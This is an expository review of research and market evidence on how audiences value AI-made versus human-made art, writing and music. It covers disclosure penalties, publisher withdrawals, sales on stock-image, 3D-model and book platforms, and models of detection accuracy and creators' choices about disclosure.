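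Fear of AI mistakes cannot fully explain this. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on “The transparency dilemma”*, quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI system doing the same task alone. They argue that this happens because disclosing AI use makes the person's conduct seem less legitimate. People expect a grading program to grade, but they don't expect a professor to hand the grading to a program. In the marketing experiment, people lost trust in the brand as well as in whoever had made the content.

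*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) breaks legitimacy down further. Its example is a personnel manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to choose which job candidates to interview. Colleagues may find this odd, then conclude that she is not committed to the job, and then doubt that the list reflects her own judgment. An experiment and a replication supported this sequence. But the researchers randomised only the disclosure, not the beliefs, so the evidence that each doubt leads to the next is weaker than the evidence that disclosure reduces trust.

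Many people who use AI seem to expect this reaction. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who used AI at work anticipated negative evaluations and received them. Carnevale cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of employees hid their use of AI tools, and an Adobe survey in which about 83% of creative professionals said they used AI. If those figures are roughly right, the people who face a penalty for disclosure are a more candid minority of those who use AI.

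### Exposure by somebody else

Staying silent about AI use is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when a third party revealed it, for example after running a detector.

The researchers suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy, but that depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an illustrator's clients would trust her 20 points less if she disclosed her use of AI and 30 points less if she were exposed. If she keeps quiet, her expected loss is 30 points multiplied by the chance of exposure. Silence loses her less trust on average if that chance is below two-thirds, and at a chance of one in ten her expected loss is only 3 points. A purely self-interested illustrator would keep quiet in most markets where exposure is rare, even though exposure is the worst outcome.

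The horror novel *Shy Girl* lost its publisher after readers suspected that AI had written it. Mia Ballard self-published the book in February 2025, and it collected good early reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, then acquired it and planned a US release for May 2026. Early that year, readers began picking apart passages online, and one Goodreads reviewer was "quite certain" that ChatGPT had written it. *The New York Times* approached Hachette with evidence that the novel was largely AI-written, according to Somers (2026) in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*. Hachette dropped the book a day later, according to The Washington Times (2026). It had concluded that AI generated large portions of the text, so it cancelled the US release and stopped selling the British edition, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror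 novel Shy Girl from shelves*.

Ballard denies using AI herself and blames an acquaintance who edited the book. Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use* quotes her as saying, "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do." If her account is true, the reputational penalty for the book's AI text fell on the wrong person, because readers know the author's name and rarely know the editor's.

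Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that in May 2026, readers of Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* found citations and quotations that were invented by chatbots or apparently fabricated, including quotations attributed to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. A false quotation would damage a non-fiction author's reputation however it got into the book, so the anger at Rosenbaum can't show how much readers object to AI itself. By contrast, Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* without anyone needing to find a factual error in it.

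### Anger and lasting commercial harm

McDonald's Netherlands pulled a Christmas advertisement after viewers objected to its use of AI, and Coca-Cola was criticized for AI-generated holiday visuals, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*. The McDonald's case shows that public anger can make a company abandon work it has paid for, but not that the company lost sales. Showing that would require comparing its sales before and after the advertisement with sales in a similar market where it never ran.

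Withdrawing a work also makes it impossible to observe whether readers would have kept buying it, as happened when Hachette stopped selling *Shy Girl*. Ballard clearly lost a US release, but Hachette made that decision and may have been more worried about its own reputation than about any fall in demand. Even if her next book sells badly, cautious publishers and booksellers could be as responsible as readers.

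Success stories about avoiding AI have the same weakness. The clothing brand Aerie pledged in October 2025 never to use AI to generate or alter images of people, and its sales in the last quarter of that year were 23% higher than a year earlier. Its products, prices and other advertising could all have contributed, and the pledge was new for most of that quarter.

The trust experiments measure opinions, and the researchers don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. There is good evidence that AI use lowers people's opinion of a maker in the short run, and clear evidence that some makers have lost contracts or campaigns. Whether customers stay away for months afterwards is unknown.

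### What readers believe about a news outlet

The British news experiment by Adena and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a penalty carries over, because it measured demand for other work from the same source. Its 2,870 participants saw an article from the news site The Conversation beside either a real photograph or a matching AI picture, with or without a line giving the picture's source. They then chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter, and only afterwards said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

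| Picture shown | Thought it was AI | Wanted the newsletter: everyone | Those who thought it real | Those who thought it AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| Real photo, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| AI picture, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% | 41.2% | 33.4% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's regression estimates. Demand was 6 to 10 points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-generated, but it hardly depended on which picture they had seen. The gap was about as large for the uncredited real photograph as for the unlabelled AI picture. People who thought that photograph was AI-generated also rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and quality 0.74 standard deviations lower than people who recognised it as real. One participant who saw the AI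 label assumed that the whole article was AI-generated.

Adena and colleagues explain the gap as a reasonable inference about the outlet. Suppose half of all outlets have high standards, and readers think pictures are AI-made 40% of the time at those outlets and 60% of the time at the rest. A reader who thinks a picture is AI-made should then put the chance that the outlet has high standards at 40%, and a reader who doesn't should put it at 60%. Since the newsletter's value depends on the outlet's standards, the first reader is less likely to want it.

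The paper concludes that beliefs drive behaviour, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Nobody assigned participants their beliefs, and participants reported them after deciding about the newsletter. Someone who already distrusted the news, or disliked the article, might have turned down the newsletter and then guessed "AI" when asked about the picture. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, a study with ten newsrooms, found that many people bring existing scepticism and worry about AI to their judgments of its use in journalism.

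Adena and colleagues used randomly assigned source lines to try to isolate the effect of believing that a picture is AI-generated. The AI label raised the share who thought the AI picture was AI by about 6 points, and the agency credit lowered the share who thought this of the real photograph by about 4. Opinions of the outlet moved with these shifts in the direction expected if belief matters. The estimate for newsletter demand is too imprecise to distinguish a large loss from no loss, and both estimates are fragile because the shifts in belief were so small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that believing a picture is AI-generated lowers people's opinion of the outlet than that it reduces demand for the newsletter.

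### Suspicion in book reviews

Some Amazon reviewers accuse books of being AI-generated unprompted. Dibia had a language model score 863 critical reviews from 1 to 10 for how strongly they alleged AI authorship, and counted scores of 5 or more as accusations. The model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), though two of them made no such claim. The sample included only one- to three-star reviews that other shoppers had found helpful, so the share among all readers is probably lower.

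| Bestseller category | Critical reviews | Alleging AI authorship | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

All 13 accusations in the generative AI category concern three books, so the 35.1% rate reflects those titles more than books on the subject in general. The two self-help reviews are the ones that made no claim about AI.

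Dibia distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. In "ambient" suspicion, readers use "AI-generated" as a general insult for writing they find formulaic, as when reviewers applied it to books published before ChatGPT. "Corroborated" suspicion arises when several reviewers of one book independently point to specific evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist. One reviewer of a security guide blamed "AI slop", poor editing or a writer with imperfect English, apparently without caring which it was.

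Reviewers' agreement that AI wrote a book is not enough without specific evidence of how it was produced. All six accusations in computer security concerned guides to the CompTIA certification exams for IT workers, and four concerned the same guide. None cited a missing author or visible AI output. Exam guides follow a published list of topics and would read as formulaic whoever wrote them, so four readers could easily make the same mistake. Only four of the eight books with two or more accusations also had such evidence.

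Reviewers who find a book shallow are more likely to allege AI authorship if the book is about AI. In Dibia's data, 13.0% of reviews that complained strongly of shallow content in books about AI also made this allegation, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. Books about AI may well contain more AI text, but their readers also have AI in mind as an explanation, and the data can't separate the two causes. Self-published books also attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers, which could reflect more use of AI, a prejudice against self-publishing, or both.

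None of this came with lower sales within the sample, which contains only books that had already sold well. Accused books ranked no worse than the others, even after adjusting for differences between categories, and seven of the 20 books in their category's top three had been accused at least once.

### The cost to human makers

Audiences can penalize people for AI they never used. The cookware brand Le Creuset hired the video artist Ian Padgham, who spent days shooting footage and editing it frame by frame. Commenters asked whether the video was AI, and some did not believe the company's denial, according to PYMNTS. Padgham said such comments had increased sharply over six months. LEGO anticipated the problem and used the hashtag #HonestlyItsNotAI for a World Cup campaign with four famous footballers.

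The news experiment gives a rough idea of the harm such mistakes might do. Among people who recognised the uncredited photograph as real, 41.1% wanted the newsletter, compared with 36.5% of everyone who saw it. If the mistaken belief caused the whole difference, the outlet lost about one sign-up in nine over a real photograph. This is best treated as an upper estimate, because some of the people who misjudged the photograph probably distrusted the outlet already. Still, viewers in the detection tests wrongly flagged between 14% and 44% of human pictures and clips, so even a modest loss per accusation would affect many honest makers.

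False accusations also take up artists' time and limit writers' choice of style. An illustrator may have to keep drafts, film herself at work or draw live for doubters, and her customers don't pay for those hours. One reader suspected that AI was used to write *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI, partly because of its em dashes. A writer who likes dashes must now either give them up or risk the same suspicion.

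The burden probably falls hardest on people without an established name. Participants in the soundtrack experiment assumed that the student had relied more on AI than Zimmer had, though they had no evidence about either. A beginner whose work is unusually polished is likely to face the same assumption, with less earlier work to point to in reply. But a long record can also give readers grounds for suspicion. One reviewer of *Martha Stewart's Gardening Handbook* had read many of Stewart's books and articles, and suspected AI because this one didn't sound like her.

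## What buyers pay and choose when AI and human work compete

People can think less of an AI picture or its seller without giving anything up, but refusing to buy the picture means going without or paying more for something else. Some people who rate AI work poorly may therefore buy it anyway, while others may refuse on principle to buy AI work they like. Evidence on what buyers do comes from payment experiments and a few markets where AI and human work compete.

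### What a price gap can show

Suppose a print shop sells a painter's harbour scene for $40 and an AI-generated one for $12. The human-made premium is the full $28 difference, whatever its causes. The painter's picture may be better, or buyers may suspect that the AI file will look blurred at poster size. The painter also has to charge $40 to cover her time, while competing AI sellers can undercut one another until the price barely covers paper and ink. If buyers who knew the two prints were equally good would pay only $3 more for the painter's, their preference for human origin is worth $3, and other factors account for the remaining $25.

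Buyers may prefer human work even when it sells for the same price as AI work. Some stock-image sites charge the same for every picture, so that preference can show up only in which pictures people choose. Those choices also depend on how much of each kind is on offer, so human sellers can lose business to AI pictures even when buyers prefer human ones. If a search returns 50 human pictures and 50 AI ones, and a buyer is half as likely to pick any given AI picture, AI will still take a third of the sales.

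### Bids with real money

People who are simply asked what they would pay lose nothing by exaggerating. One remedy, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, makes the truth their best answer. Suppose the end of a story is worth 20 cents to a reader. She states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the ending at that price. Otherwise she can't buy it. If she overstates her value as 30 cents, she may have to pay 25 cents for something worth 20 to her. If she understates it as 10 cents, she may miss the chance to buy it for 15.

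In a second-price auction, rival bidders, rather than a computer, set the price. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Both methods work only if people understand why it is in their interest to bid what the item is worth to them, and few first-time bidders will see this without an explanation.

### Why payment experiments disagree

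*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) used the random-price method with 654 Americans. Everyone read the first part of the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. The story broke off as a professor began replying to a student who had used AI for a fiction assignment. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text for it.

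The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, close to the average drop of 0.24 in the 16 writing experiments. Payments averaged about 18 cents and differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups, while working time differed by 0.04 minutes. Over a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they offered about the same under either label.

This is weaker evidence of a gap between opinions and spending than it seems. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should have cut payments by only about 1.3 cents. Judging by the reported p-value, the margin of error on the difference in payments was about two cents either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large fall in payments, but not the small one expected from the drop in ratings.

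The experiment's design may also have hidden some reluctance to buy AI writing. Participants were paying to finish a story they had already started, whereas a bookshop customer decides before starting to read. Among those who said they would pay more for human writing, 63.9% gave concern for writers' livelihoods as a reason. But participants paid by giving up part of a bonus, which had no obvious effect on a writer's income, so they had little chance to act on that concern.

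An art auction produced a similar result. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a plan for a laboratory auction of human and AI images that online viewers could not tell apart. The title of their 2025 working paper on the auction, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, gives the main finding. But the plan called for only 60 bidders in each of four groups. If an AI label lowered bids by 0.24 standard deviations, a comparison of two groups that size would miss the effect about three times in four.

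*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a plan for a larger follow-up with 1,068 people from the general population. Each would have £12 and bid against three others in ten auctions, either for small art prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. The researchers would first discard items whose origin people could guess. They would then pair each human item with an AI item for which other people, not knowing the origin, had said they would pay a similar amount. Bidders would learn the true origin, so the study needed no deception. The researchers predicted lower bids for the AI items, both prints and mugs.

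In July 2026, Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced a working paper by the same three researchers and Timo Heinrich. It covers consumer preferences in "two domains", apparently the prints and the mugs. The new title uses "preferences" instead of "indifference", which may mean the larger sample revealed a difference, but we can't tell the direction or size of any difference from the title.

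Disclosing AI authorship seems to reduce payment for music, at least among some listeners. *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies of German-speaking participants. The first surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before most had heard of generative AI, and found no clear rejection of AI music. In the second, 425 people listened to electronic dance music in 2024, and disclosing that AI had made it did not lower their ratings, with or without vocals.

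The third study, also from 2024, tested 1,248 regular listeners to pop and electronic dance music. It varied whether a song was made by AI or a human, and whether listeners were told. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and valued them as highly as the human ones. Disclosure made listeners less willing to hear the AI songs again and reduced what they would pay for them. In a ProMarket article, the researchers add that this effect came mainly from pop listeners. Pop fans may care more about the singer as a person, while dance music fans may mostly want a good beat, but the study did not test this.

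The type of product also mattered in the randomised experiments reported in *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?* (Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which covered a functional product, a creative one and a hybrid of the two. Psychological value, the paper's term for a buyer's intrinsic desire for a product, was important for creative products such as wall art. But telling people that a human had made the product had no effect for either the functional or the highly creative one, whereas the advertising copy experiment described by MIT Sloan found favouritism towards human work.

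Readers showed a broader preference for human work when they saw it alongside AI work. For *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market*, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions showed about 1,100 American adults two new books in their favourite genre, one labelled as written by AI and the other as written by a person. People said they would pay more for the human book, and they preferred it when the two cost the same. The gap was smaller for non-fiction. Of the explanations tested, the effort people thought had gone into each book best explained the gap.

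The book and story studies probably disagree partly because Abel and Johnson's readers saw only one label, while NIM's participants saw the human book beside the AI one. Such a comparison can raise opinions of the human work, and it can even help artists who use AI. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people gave a human artist more credit for work made jointly with AI if they had first seen art made by AI alone. An online shop that lists labelled AI books beside human ones is more like NIM's study, while a playlist that plays one labelled song at a time is more like the single-label experiments.

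Whether people spend real money may also affect the results. The story study and the laboratory auctions put money at stake and found no clear fall in payment, while NIM's participants only said what they would pay. Neither experiment was precise enough to rule out a modest fall, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks, and the results don't establish that people exaggerate their objections to AI when no money is at stake. An experiment on a single good that varied both the stakes and the number of labels people saw would show how much each matters.

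### A stock-image site where labelled AI sold well

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which sells pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the site began accepting AI images and required sellers to label them, and buyers could see the labels. According to Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, the site still banned AI images that contained brand names and kept AI images out of markets mainly for editorial use.

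These bans gave the researchers a comparison group. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they subtracted the change in markets that banned AI from the change over the same period in markets that admitted it. If sales rose by 10% in the first group and by 50% in the second, for example, they would attribute roughly 40 percentage points to AI. The sample covered over 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and other sellers.

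| Monthly outcome | Estimated effect of admitting AI |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | Up 88% (about 940) |
| Sellers who did not use AI | Down 23% (about 230) |
| New images | Up 78% (about 4,900) |
| New images made without AI | Down by about 800 |
| Total image sales | Up 39% |

Sales of images made without AI also fell substantially, so buyers were replacing some human images with AI ones as well as buying more overall. The site charges the same price for every image, through a monthly subscription that covers a set number. Anyone who disliked AI could have avoided it with a little searching and without paying more, but many evidently did not.

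The sales figures don't show that buyers preferred AI images to human ones of equal quality, though Waikar describes them as choosing AI over human work. AI sellers added thousands of pictures a month, enough to win a good share of sales even if buyers slightly favoured human work. The number of new images rose by twice the percentage that sales did, and any one picture became less likely to sell.

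The estimated loss of human work could be too high if artists moved between markets. An illustrator who gave up drawing cats might start photographing branded trainers, which AI sellers could not offer. That move would reduce human work where AI competed and increase it in the comparison group, so the researchers would count it twice.

Weaker sellers seem to have left first. Goldberg and Lam predicted each image's sales as a rough measure of its quality, and the average prediction for new images rose by about 2%. Some of this increase came from human artists who stayed. Human sellers also fared better in markets for pictures of people. The site requires the subject's legal permission for these pictures, which is harder to supply for a generated face. In some niche markets, production shifted almost completely to AI.

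### A 3D-model shop where AI sold poorly

AI did much worse at CGTrader, a marketplace where game designers, architects and video producers buy 3D models. *Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the company's own report on sales between June 2025 and May 2026. AI-generated models made up one in six uploads but only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue.

The gap between AI's one-in-six share of new uploads and its 2.6% share of sales may exaggerate how far buyers avoided AI. CGTrader began accepting AI models only about a year before the article appeared, and its catalogue contains more than two million models. If designers uploaded 300,000 models that year and one-sixth were made with AI, those 50,000 would be about 2.5% of the catalogue, almost the same as AI's share of sales. The true number of uploads could be much higher or lower, but sales come from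 a catalogue built up over many years, so new uploads alone are a poor basis for comparison.

AI-made models accounted for 2.6% of sales but only 1.1% of revenue, so an average AI sale brought in about 42% as much as an average sale of a human-made model. The two groups may not be comparable, though, because designers may use AI mostly for simple objects that would be cheap whoever made them.

Customers' complaints suggest that quality accounts for much of the gap. CGTrader reports that 20% of its customers had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one that worked well, so four in five of those who reported trying AI were disappointed. Chief executive Dalia Lasaite told Rogelberg that buyers didn't hate AI but wanted very high quality. CGTrader has some interest in telling designers that human work still sells, because it depends on them for most of its sales. But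 the complaints fit Lasaite's explanation better than a simple objection to machine origin.

### Human artists and writers in crowded markets

Human creators can lose out even when the work is free to view. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing anime- and manga-style art. Viewing is free, and artists earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers or taking requests. On 3 October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI produced about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics, because the generator could not reliably keep a character looking the same between panels.

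The researchers used comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators and left out artists who had adopted AI. They estimate that the launch reduced illustrators' uploads by 10.1%, and by 14.3% among those who linked to sites where they sold their work. If AI also discouraged some comic artists, the true fall was larger than estimated. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, a sign that viewers had less attention for each one.

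Uploads fell further among artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, which suggests direct competition, though some illustrators may also have posted less in protest or for fear that AI companies would train on their work. The most exposed illustrators responded by avoiding the descriptive tags common on AI posts and by drawing characters from more series. None of this shows that viewers preferred AI pictures, since a flood of new posts can push an artist's work out of sight regardless of what viewers think of it.

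Self-published fiction is a harder test of demand because readers pay for the books and sellers don't tell them about AI. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 novels and other genre-fiction books through an AI detector and matched the results to Amazon sales. The books came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether they contained AI text. The table shows each group's share of the market from pre-orders to 90 days after release.

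| Share of text detected as AI | Books | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, books with more than 25% AI text sold about half as many copies as books with none and brought in about 8% less per copy. The books had no AI labels, so a disclosure penalty can't explain the difference. Readers may have noticed weaker writing in the AI-heavy books or suspected AI from the cover or preview. Their writers may also have had fewer followers or spent less on advertising.

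AI's share of books on Amazon could be higher than the table suggests. Dibia cites an estimate that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained some AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded books that never sold well enough to rank in Amazon's top 1.5 million, and these probably included many AI books. The detector may also have missed AI text produced by skilled users. If those users' books sold well, the group with no detected AI would look more successful than human authors really were.

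Some books with substantial AI text sold well. The bestselling one earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission, from 80,431 copies sold in a year. By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of copies sold in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books also reduce human authors' earnings, an effect they call dilution. Over the study period, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book more than halved. These figures overstate the change because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and adds new releases every quarter. The number of selling books would have risen steeply even without AI, and older books usually earn less than new ones.

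Comparing books over the same period around their release avoids this problem. By this measure, books released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023 in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no detected AI text, earnings fell in seven of the eight groups. They rose by 35% in the other group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text had appeared latest and was least common. Competition from AI would produce this pattern, but with only eight groups, something else about fantasy could explain it. Earnings also rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, so AI cannot be the only influence.

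Human books lost more of their lead in genres where many titles were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can abandon a dull novel and start another at no extra charge, so choosing well matters less. The stock-image site's customers also paid by subscription.

### Where buyers accept labelled AI

A customer of the stock-image site can judge almost everything that matters before choosing a picture. If a journalist needs a picture of someone filling a car with petrol, she can check the hands and the pump herself, and few of her readers will ask who took the photograph. The site also reviews submissions by hand for technical quality, which removes some bad AI work before she sees it. A CGTrader customer, however, may discover that a 3D model is badly built only after paying for it and starting work. Work labelled as AI-made should therefore sell more easily where buyers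 can inspect it fully, where a bad choice does little harm, and where buyers care more about using the work than about feeling connected to its maker.

Expensive art is a partial exception, since its buyers care who made it. In November 2024, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at auction for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art in early 2025, with work by computer-art pioneers such as Harold Cohen, although about 6,500 people signed an open letter against it, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025). These works were by a famous robot or named artists, so buyers may have been paying for a reputation or a place in art history. A high price for one such work is weak evidence of demand for anonymous AI prints.

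Besides labeling, the stock-image site and CGTrader differ in how well AI could make the products they sell. Image generators were already producing usable pictures in 2022, while many 3D models on sale in 2025 and 2026 evidently still didn't work properly. CGTrader could use its sales records to test whether buyers are avoiding poor quality or AI itself. A background object such as a rock only has to look right from a distance, but a character has to bend and move. If AI rocks sell as well as human-made rocks at the same price and AI characters do not, buyers are avoiding joints that don't bend properly. If AI rocks also sell badly despite looking just as good, buyers are probably avoiding the label.

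## How the accuracy of detection sets market prices

The stock-image site required labels, so its customers could see which pictures were AI-made. Most shops selling prints, songs or novels don't provide this information, so a buyer who prefers human work has to guess. The price she will pay for an unlabelled work depends on how much AI work is on sale and how reliably anyone can spot it.

### The price of an unflagged print

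Suppose any harbour print is worth v = $10 to a buyer, and knowing that a person painted it adds h = $40. Each print passes a detector, which could be software or the buyer's own eye, and comes out either flagged as AI or unflagged. Buyers bid each print up to what they expect it to be worth, so an unflagged print sells for:

price = v + h × (chance that an unflagged print is human)

Bayes' rule gives that chance. If a is the share of prints that are AI-made, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

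chance = (1 − a)(1 − F) / [(1 − a)(1 − F) + a(1 − H)]

The numerator counts the unflagged human prints, and the denominator adds the unflagged AI prints. For video, Shykula and colleagues measured a hit rate of 52.6% (AI work correctly flagged) and a false alarm rate of 24% (human work wrongly flagged). At those rates, if half of 1,000 prints are AI-made, 380 human prints and 237 AI prints go unflagged. An unflagged print then has a 61.6% chance of being human and sells for $34.60. If nine in ten are AI-made, only 76 of the 503 unflagged prints are human, and the price falls to about $16. In that second market, a detector with 95% hits and 2% false alarms would leave 98 human prints and 45 AI prints unflagged, and the price would rise to about $37.40.

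The same method gives the price of a flagged print, which is still sometimes human-made, and each kind of seller's average earnings. In the table, "weak" means the video viewers' rates and "strong" means 95% and 2%.

| AI share | Detector | Unflagged print | Flagged print | Painter's average | AI seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Weak | $34.6 | $22.5 | $31.7 | $28.3 |
| 50% | Strong | $48.1 | $10.8 | $47.3 | $12.7 |
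| 90% | Weak | $16.0 | $11.9 | $15.1 | $13.9 |
| 90% | Strong | $37.4 | $10.1 | $36.9 | $11.5 |

The average price of all prints is $30 when half are AI-made and $14 when nine in ten are, whichever detector is used. As long as the mix of sellers stays fixed, better detection only moves money between them. In the market with nine AI prints to every painting, the strong detector lowers the price of each AI print by about $2.40 and raises the price of each painting by about $21.80.

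When nine in ten prints are AI-made, misses lower the unflagged price much more than false alarms do. Removing every false alarm from the weak detector would raise that price only from $16 to $17.60, because most unflagged prints would still be AI-made. Raising the detector's hit rate to 95% and leaving false alarms at 24% would raise the price to $35.10. But a painter would then average only $29.40 a print, since nearly a quarter of her work would still sell at the flagged price.

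The $40 is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the true figure. McGurk and Khachaturov cite Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI submissions, as a sign that some people want a separate market for human art, but they say it is not yet evidence of a lasting price premium. If h is smaller, every gap in the table shrinks in proportion.

The formula also assumes that buyers know the AI share. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested a similar assumption in a simulated market where participants could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them "lemons". With no information about individual systems, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slowly over the rounds. If art buyers also adjust too little, prices will fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Buyers who think 70% of prints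 are AI-made when the true share is 90% would pay about $26 for an unflagged print instead of $16. The extra $10 would go mostly to AI sellers, who own most of the unflagged prints.

### Which painters leave

A painter stops selling when her average revenue per print no longer covers her costs. Suppose 100 painters have costs spread evenly from nothing to $50 a print and compete with 100 AI prints that cost almost nothing to make. Under the weak detector, the painters average $31.70 a print at first, so those with costs above that leave. Their exit raises the AI share, which lowers the price and drives out more painters, until 51 remain.

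| AI prints on sale | Detector | Painters who stay | Highest cost a painter can cover | AI seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Weak | 51 | $25.5 | $22.5 |
| 100 | Strong | 94 | $47.2 | $12.6 |
| 900 | Weak | 23 | $11.3 | $11.0 |
| 900 | Strong | 66 | $33.2 | $11.2 |

This is a milder version of Akerlof's used-car market. Trade never stops altogether, because even a known AI print is worth $10, and any painter who can work for less than that will stay. But every painter who leaves could have made a painting that costs less than $50 to produce and is worth $50 to a buyer. The painters who leave are those whose work takes longest, so if slow work is also better in ways that buyers can't see, the market loses its best painters first.

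Akerlof also observed that when a seller offers good quality, most of the return goes to the whole group whose average it raises. For example, a painter who stays in the market makes every unflagged print more credible, including the AI-generated ones, but receives no payment for doing so.

AI sellers gain from weak detection as long as there are enough painters to be mistaken for. With 100 AI prints on sale, the prints average $22.50 under the weak detector and $12.60 under the strong one. With 900, they average slightly less under the weak detector, $11.00 against $11.20, because weak detection has driven away most of the painters whose reputation the AI sellers benefited from. No single AI seller has a reason to hold back, though, since one more AI print hardly changes the mix.

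Evidence from the wider labour market doesn't yet show losses on this scale. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models, and finds little sign of lower earnings in the more exposed ones through 2023, though the results for employment are more mixed. The data end early, and occupation-wide averages could hide losses among artists who sell to strangers online.

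### When creators choose whether to disclose

On many platforms, creators who use AI must decide whether to disclose it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models that decision. In the model, a human-made work has quality 1 and costs its creator c. An AI work has quality q, which may be above or below 1, and costs a fraction δ of c. The platform keeps a share r of revenue, which is proportional to quality.

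Viewers who learn that a work is AI-made value it at only f × q. The discount factor f lies between 0 and 1 and varies between creators. It might be low for a filmed memoir and high for a set of background textures. A detector classifies works correctly with probability β. If it catches a creator hiding AI use, the platform imposes a penalty p, and viewers multiply the work's value by a further trust factor k. A creator's expected profit is then:

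- human-made: (1 − r) − c
- hidden AI: (1 − r)[β(fkq − p) + (1 − β)q] − δc
- disclosed AI: (1 − r)fq − δc

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. Suppose also that AI work is half as good again as human work (q = 1.5) and costs 20% less to make (δ = 0.8). The penalty that earns the platform most is then about 0.12, and three creators would face these profits:

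| Value left after an AI label (f) | Human-made | Hidden AI | Disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The first creator works by hand, the second hides the AI and the third discloses it. If f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 46% of creators work by hand, 21% hide their AI use and 33% disclose it. Hiding is most tempting for a creator whose audience moderately dislikes AI, because one whose audience hates it has too much to lose if caught, and one whose audience hardly minds loses little by disclosing.

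As AI work improves, the platform's best penalty for concealing AI use changes. At first it is high enough to stop all concealment. Later the platform accepts some concealment, because a penalty high enough to end it would also discourage AI work that viewers enjoy. Once AI work is good enough, the best penalty is zero and nobody makes human work any more.

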